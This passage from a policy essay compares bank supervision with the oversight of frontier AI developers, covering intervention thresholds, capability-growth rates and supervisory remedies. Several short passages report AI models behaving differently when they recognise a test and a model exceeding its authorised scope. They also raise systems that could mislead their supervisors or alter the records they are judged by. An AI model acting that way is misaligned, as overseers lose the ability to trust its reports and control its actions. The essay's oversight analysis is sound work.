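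The same rigidity can lead to expensive mistakes. Suppose a model breaks into 13 of the 40 networks, when the threshold is 12, or 30%. With such a small sample, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 48%, so officials might restrict a model that belongs at the watch level. A quick second test on 40 new networks would reduce the error, and the restriction could stay in place meanwhile. The OCC handles urgent orders to weak banks similarly. A bank can appeal within 14 days, but the order normally remains in force while the OCC considers the appeal.

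Fixed steps can also give false comfort. Silicon Valley Bank's good capital ratios did not justify leaving 31 supervisory findings open, and an AI model that fails to break into any network may still be able to imitate someone's relative on the telephone. The 1991 law therefore leaves supervisors' other powers intact and lets them, after a hearing, treat an unsafe bank more strictly than its capital ratios require. An AI statute would need both provisions.

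### Mehta's mix of trailing measures and sharp triggers

Mehta would base ordinary controls on trailing measures, which look back over a recent period, and add sharp triggers for dangerous test results.

In the worked ladder, the trailing measure might be the average of the last three monthly tests. Suppose a developer's models break into 2, 3 and 4 networks, and a new model then breaks into 18. The average of the last three results is about 8, which only triggers the watch level. If the next result is also 18, the average rises to about 13 and the restrictions begin. A sharp trigger at 12 networks would have imposed them a month earlier, on the day of the first high result.

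The trailing average is still useful below the trigger. Officials could require, say, 50 hours of outside testing for each network in the average, so that a developer's duties grew steadily as its models improved. A model that stayed at 11 networks would need 550 hours, so its developer could not avoid the work by stopping just short of 12.

The combination still leaves developers an incentive to stay below the sharp trigger, since crossing it would block a release. That incentive does harm only if a developer lowers the test score without making the model less dangerous. Officials could detect this only by giving testers enough access to draw out everything the model can do.

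## Supervising a technology that improves faster than its supervisors

Fixed intervention steps protect the public only if officials test models about as fast as developers improve them. Bank supervisors work more slowly. They usually plan their work once a year, and an examination can take up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks, according to a July 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre by Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC from 2021 to early 2025.

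METR tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every d months, then over t months:

growth = 2^(t ÷ d)

The table applies this to three doubling times. Seven months is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, four months is close to several estimates from 2026, and 89 days is METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024.

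| Growth in the horizon during | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 12-week examination | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| A yearly examination cycle | 3.3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| An 18-month rulemaking | 5.9 times | 23 times | 71 times |

Eighteen months is a realistic delay, since the original FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers about that long to hire a verifier.

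Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. If horizons double every four months, its successor would have a horizon of about three working weeks after a yearly cycle, and about nine after 18 months. A safeguard built for a system that works alone for two days may not be adequate for one that works alone for nine weeks, even though these increases would not make the model eight or 23 times as dangerous.

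### Measurements and their limits

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% reduction equals less than six weeks of progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time.

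A bigger problem is that models have become too capable for the tests to measure. In May METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. Nobody can therefore use METR's figures to tell whether the trend continued through the summer.

When Epoch AI released the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026. If officials had started an 18-month rulemaking in July 2025 with a threshold based on those problems, the test would have stopped distinguishing between the best models before the rule was final.

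### AI systems that do AI research

Progress could speed up further if AI systems do more of the research that improves them. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce those estimates.

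OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. The company aims to build a fully automated researcher by March 2028. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

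An outside check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), was less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

The share of a developer's work done by AI systems matters to supervisors, as well as the speed at which those systems improve. If AI systems write most of a developer's code, they have probably written some of the monitoring software that an examiner would rely on.

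### Evidence of steadier progress

Some measures show fast but steady improvement. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra took 13 months, only slightly faster than that average. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks have been flat. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

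This evidence counts against a sudden takeoff, but it should reassure supervisors only a little. An index can rise by the same number of points each year while the length of task a model can handle keeps doubling. Even at the slowest rate in the table, that length more than triples between yearly examinations. Forecasters have also tended to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, judged in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

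### Gaps in knowledge, speed and opposition

Supervisors of AI developers would face three separate problems. Companies understand their systems better than officials do, and the systems change before the rules do. A supervised system may also act against oversight itself.

Financial regulators have long faced gaps in knowledge and speed. The face value of privately traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something such as an interest rate or a borrower's default, rose from about $95tn at the end of 2000 to more than $670tn in mid-2008, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Congress had largely exempted these contracts from regulation in 2000 and did not reverse that decision until 2010. Lending outside banks grew in a similar way. By 2007 investment banks and investment funds were using short-term borrowing to finance long-term loans, as banks do, but without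 deposit insurance or the same capital rules.

The face value of the derivatives market took more than two and a half years to double, and regulators still fell behind. If the four-month estimate for AI time horizons is right, AI supervisors would have about an eighth of that time per doubling, though the two measures track very different things.

People in finance also resist oversight. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan understated the losses on a set of credit derivatives that eventually cost the bank about $6bn, and a Senate inquiry found that the bank had misinformed the OCC. But it was people who hid the losses, and examiners could question them and prosecutors could charge them. An AI system might itself mislead its developer as well as the supervisor, so a company that wanted to cooperate could still pass on a false account.

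The evidence for this is early. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Poor instructions can also cause a system to exceed its scope, so such results do not establish that it was resisting control. They do mean that officials cannot rely solely on a model's own account of its actions.

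### The 2026 guidance on model risk

Federal Reserve supervisors have monitored banks' use of AI for nearly a decade, according to Bowman (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money because a statistical model it uses, for example to decide who gets a loan, is faulty or misused. The two agencies and the FDIC replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, citing 15 years of experience, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote in the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving".

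The exclusion was reasonable in one respect. Under the guidance, a bank normally validates a model before using it, and then compares its outputs with what happened. This works for a model that predicts loan defaults, because borrowers either repay or don't. A system that drafts memos and writes code has no single correct output to compare with, and its supplier may change it soon after the bank validates it.

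Bowman said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technology may need a different approach. In the meantime, she expected banks to manage these systems through their other controls. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The American Banker column *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* warned that banks still had to face the risks.

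The agencies were also moving away from binding demands. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor control of models.

Events moved faster than the guidance. Earlier that April, Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, had called in the largest banks to discuss Mythos, which can find security flaws that a bank could repair or an attacker could exploit. Bowman said banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to it. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that by June examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, said that by October they were asking how banks limited, tracked and shut down AI agents, but were not yet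 prescribing how to do so.

On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the Trump administration's new term for AI. It came 201 days after the April exclusion, long enough for a horizon that doubles every four months to triple. That is fast for a bank agency, but the OCC could move this quickly partly because the framework creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

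The most useful part of the framework for AI oversight is how it ranks systems. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, based on the possible consequences of failure and how much the system does without a person. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that an agent that can start customer transactions may therefore rank above a more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Officials would not have to rewrite such tiers whenever models improved. But the idea suits banks better than frontier developers, because a developer's model can be dangerous for the knowledge it contains even if it takes no actions.

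### Hsu on category errors

In a September 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Hsu explains why supervisors struggle to fit AI into existing rules. Banks manage models, software and outside suppliers under three separate sets of controls, and a chatbot has features of all three. Managing it only as a model ignores the bank's dependence on its supplier and what the chatbot can do when connected to other systems. Applying all three could also fail, because none deals with a system that can produce behaviour nobody programmed.

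Hsu calls this kind of misclassification a category error. Before 2008, investors and regulators treated all securities with the top credit rating, AAA, as similarly safe, although some were company bonds and others were complicated bundles of mortgage debt. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed, supervisors sorted deposits in several ways but gave too little weight to whether deposits were insured, which mattered most in the run.

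In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, asked for comments on 12 practices for AI adoption, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). During the summer it also advised firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", a possible category error. It withdrew that advice in its final report on 15 October, warning that agents "do not reason like humans", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Hsu had noted that some people found the comparison with employees a useful starting point.

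An AI regulator could make similar mistakes by sorting models according to training compute or whether the developer has released them. Hsu advises regulators to revisit categories often and focus on outcomes more than processes. Revisiting categories transfers well to AI, but focusing on outcomes is risky with a frontier developer, because the first bad outcome might be a catastrophe.

### What each remedy would fix

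| | Knowledge gap | Speed gap | Opposition gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad standards | No | Yes | No |
| Continuous data | Partly | Yes | Only if AI systems cannot alter the records |
| AI tools for examiners | Partly | Yes | Only if the tools are independent of the supervised system |
| Secondments | Yes, for a time | No | No |
| Slower development | Partly | Yes | No, but it gives researchers more time |

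Broad standards help regulators keep up with the technology, as Wills argues, but detailed requirements can also change quickly if the law provides for it. Mehta proposes that officials review the list of what laboratories must report at least annually, with an emergency process for new dangers. He cites as precedent the voluntary AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023 and expanded 18 months later with a section on generative AI.

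A flexible standard helps little if officials can't act on it. Senator Warren has urged the bank agencies to drop their recent limits on examiners' criticism, arguing that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Continuous data

Hsu would reserve full examinations for high-risk matters. Software would check routine requirements, and supervisors would follow a bank's risk reports and internal audits all year. He would also replace the annual plan with priorities that officials revise continually.

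Automatic checks on an AI developer might cover its agents' permissions, security alerts and standard test results. Officials could follow the company's own risk reviews and send a full team when something looked wrong. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 4% in a week, compared with 60% during a 12-week examination.

When supervisors collect more data, intruders can steal more. In 2025 the OCC discovered that an intruder had read sensitive information about banks in the agency's email accounts. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* reports that in July 2026 the three agencies agreed on alternative ways to handle the most sensitive material, such as reading it on a bank's premises or through the bank's own systems. The essay on dedicated supervision suggests a similar approach for AI developers.

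Continuous data helps with the opposition gap only if the records are trustworthy. The developer would have to store them where the supervised systems could not change them, and people would have to check a sample against independent evidence.

### AI tools for examiners

No team of 20 people could read the daily records of thousands of agents, so examiners would need AI to search them. Tarullo and Hsu both see AI as a way to improve bank supervision. It would help examiners most by speeding up their work. It would also help them understand technical material, although someone would still have to judge whether its explanations were right.

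The agency's best tools would probably come from the companies it supervises. Khaleej Times reported that European regulators have already complained of limited access to Mythos. If AI time horizons double every four months, tools eight months behind a developer's internal models would have a horizon a quarter as long. The law could require developers to give the supervisor each model when their own researchers get it.

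A developer's model might share the blind spots of the system it was examining. Some banks guard against errors by running a second AI model and comparing the answers. A supervisor of AI developers could similarly use tools from two rival developers. If each tool missed 10% of the problems and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 1%. If they were trained on similar data and made the same mistakes, the second tool would add nothing. Officials could estimate the overlap by planting known problems in test records and counting how many both tools missed.

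### Secondments

In a secondment, a developer's engineer works for the agency for a year or so, or an official works inside a company. Secondments are the most direct way to close the knowledge gap when the agency cannot match the industry's pay. But secondees' knowledge goes out of date quickly, so the agency would need a steady supply of them.

Engineers on loan also have divided loyalties. Mehta would let laboratory staff rotate through the government's expert groups under rules that keep them out of matters involving their employers. He wants the group that handles loss of control to be independent of the laboratory submitting a report. This is sensible because a laboratory's staff may be slow to suspect a system they built.

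### Development at the supervisor's pace

The remaining remedy is to slow the technology down. In his September essay, Amodei called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. Governments could also impose a limit tied to supervision.

Suppose a developer could not build a model with more than twice the horizon of the last model examiners had finished checking. If the horizon doubled every four months, the developer would reach that limit after about 17 weeks. A 12-week examination would therefore never delay the developer, but a 26-week examination would make it wait about nine weeks in each cycle, and the horizon would double every six months instead of every four.

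Such a rule would adjust to the actual speed of progress. If those who expect steadier improvement are right and the horizon doubles only every seven months, even a 26-week examination would cause no delay. The rule would also give developers a reason to want a well-staffed agency, since a shortage of examiners would delay them. Officials could abuse the rule by working slowly, so the statute would need a deadline for each examination.

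The main technical obstacle is that the rule would need a reliable test for models with time horizons beyond 16 hours, and METR does not yet have one. There is also little political support for slowing down, and Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI. A US limit would not bind developers in other countries.

Slower development would give researchers more time to find out whether a model is misleading them before a developer uses that model to build the next one, but it would not make the model more honest with its testers.
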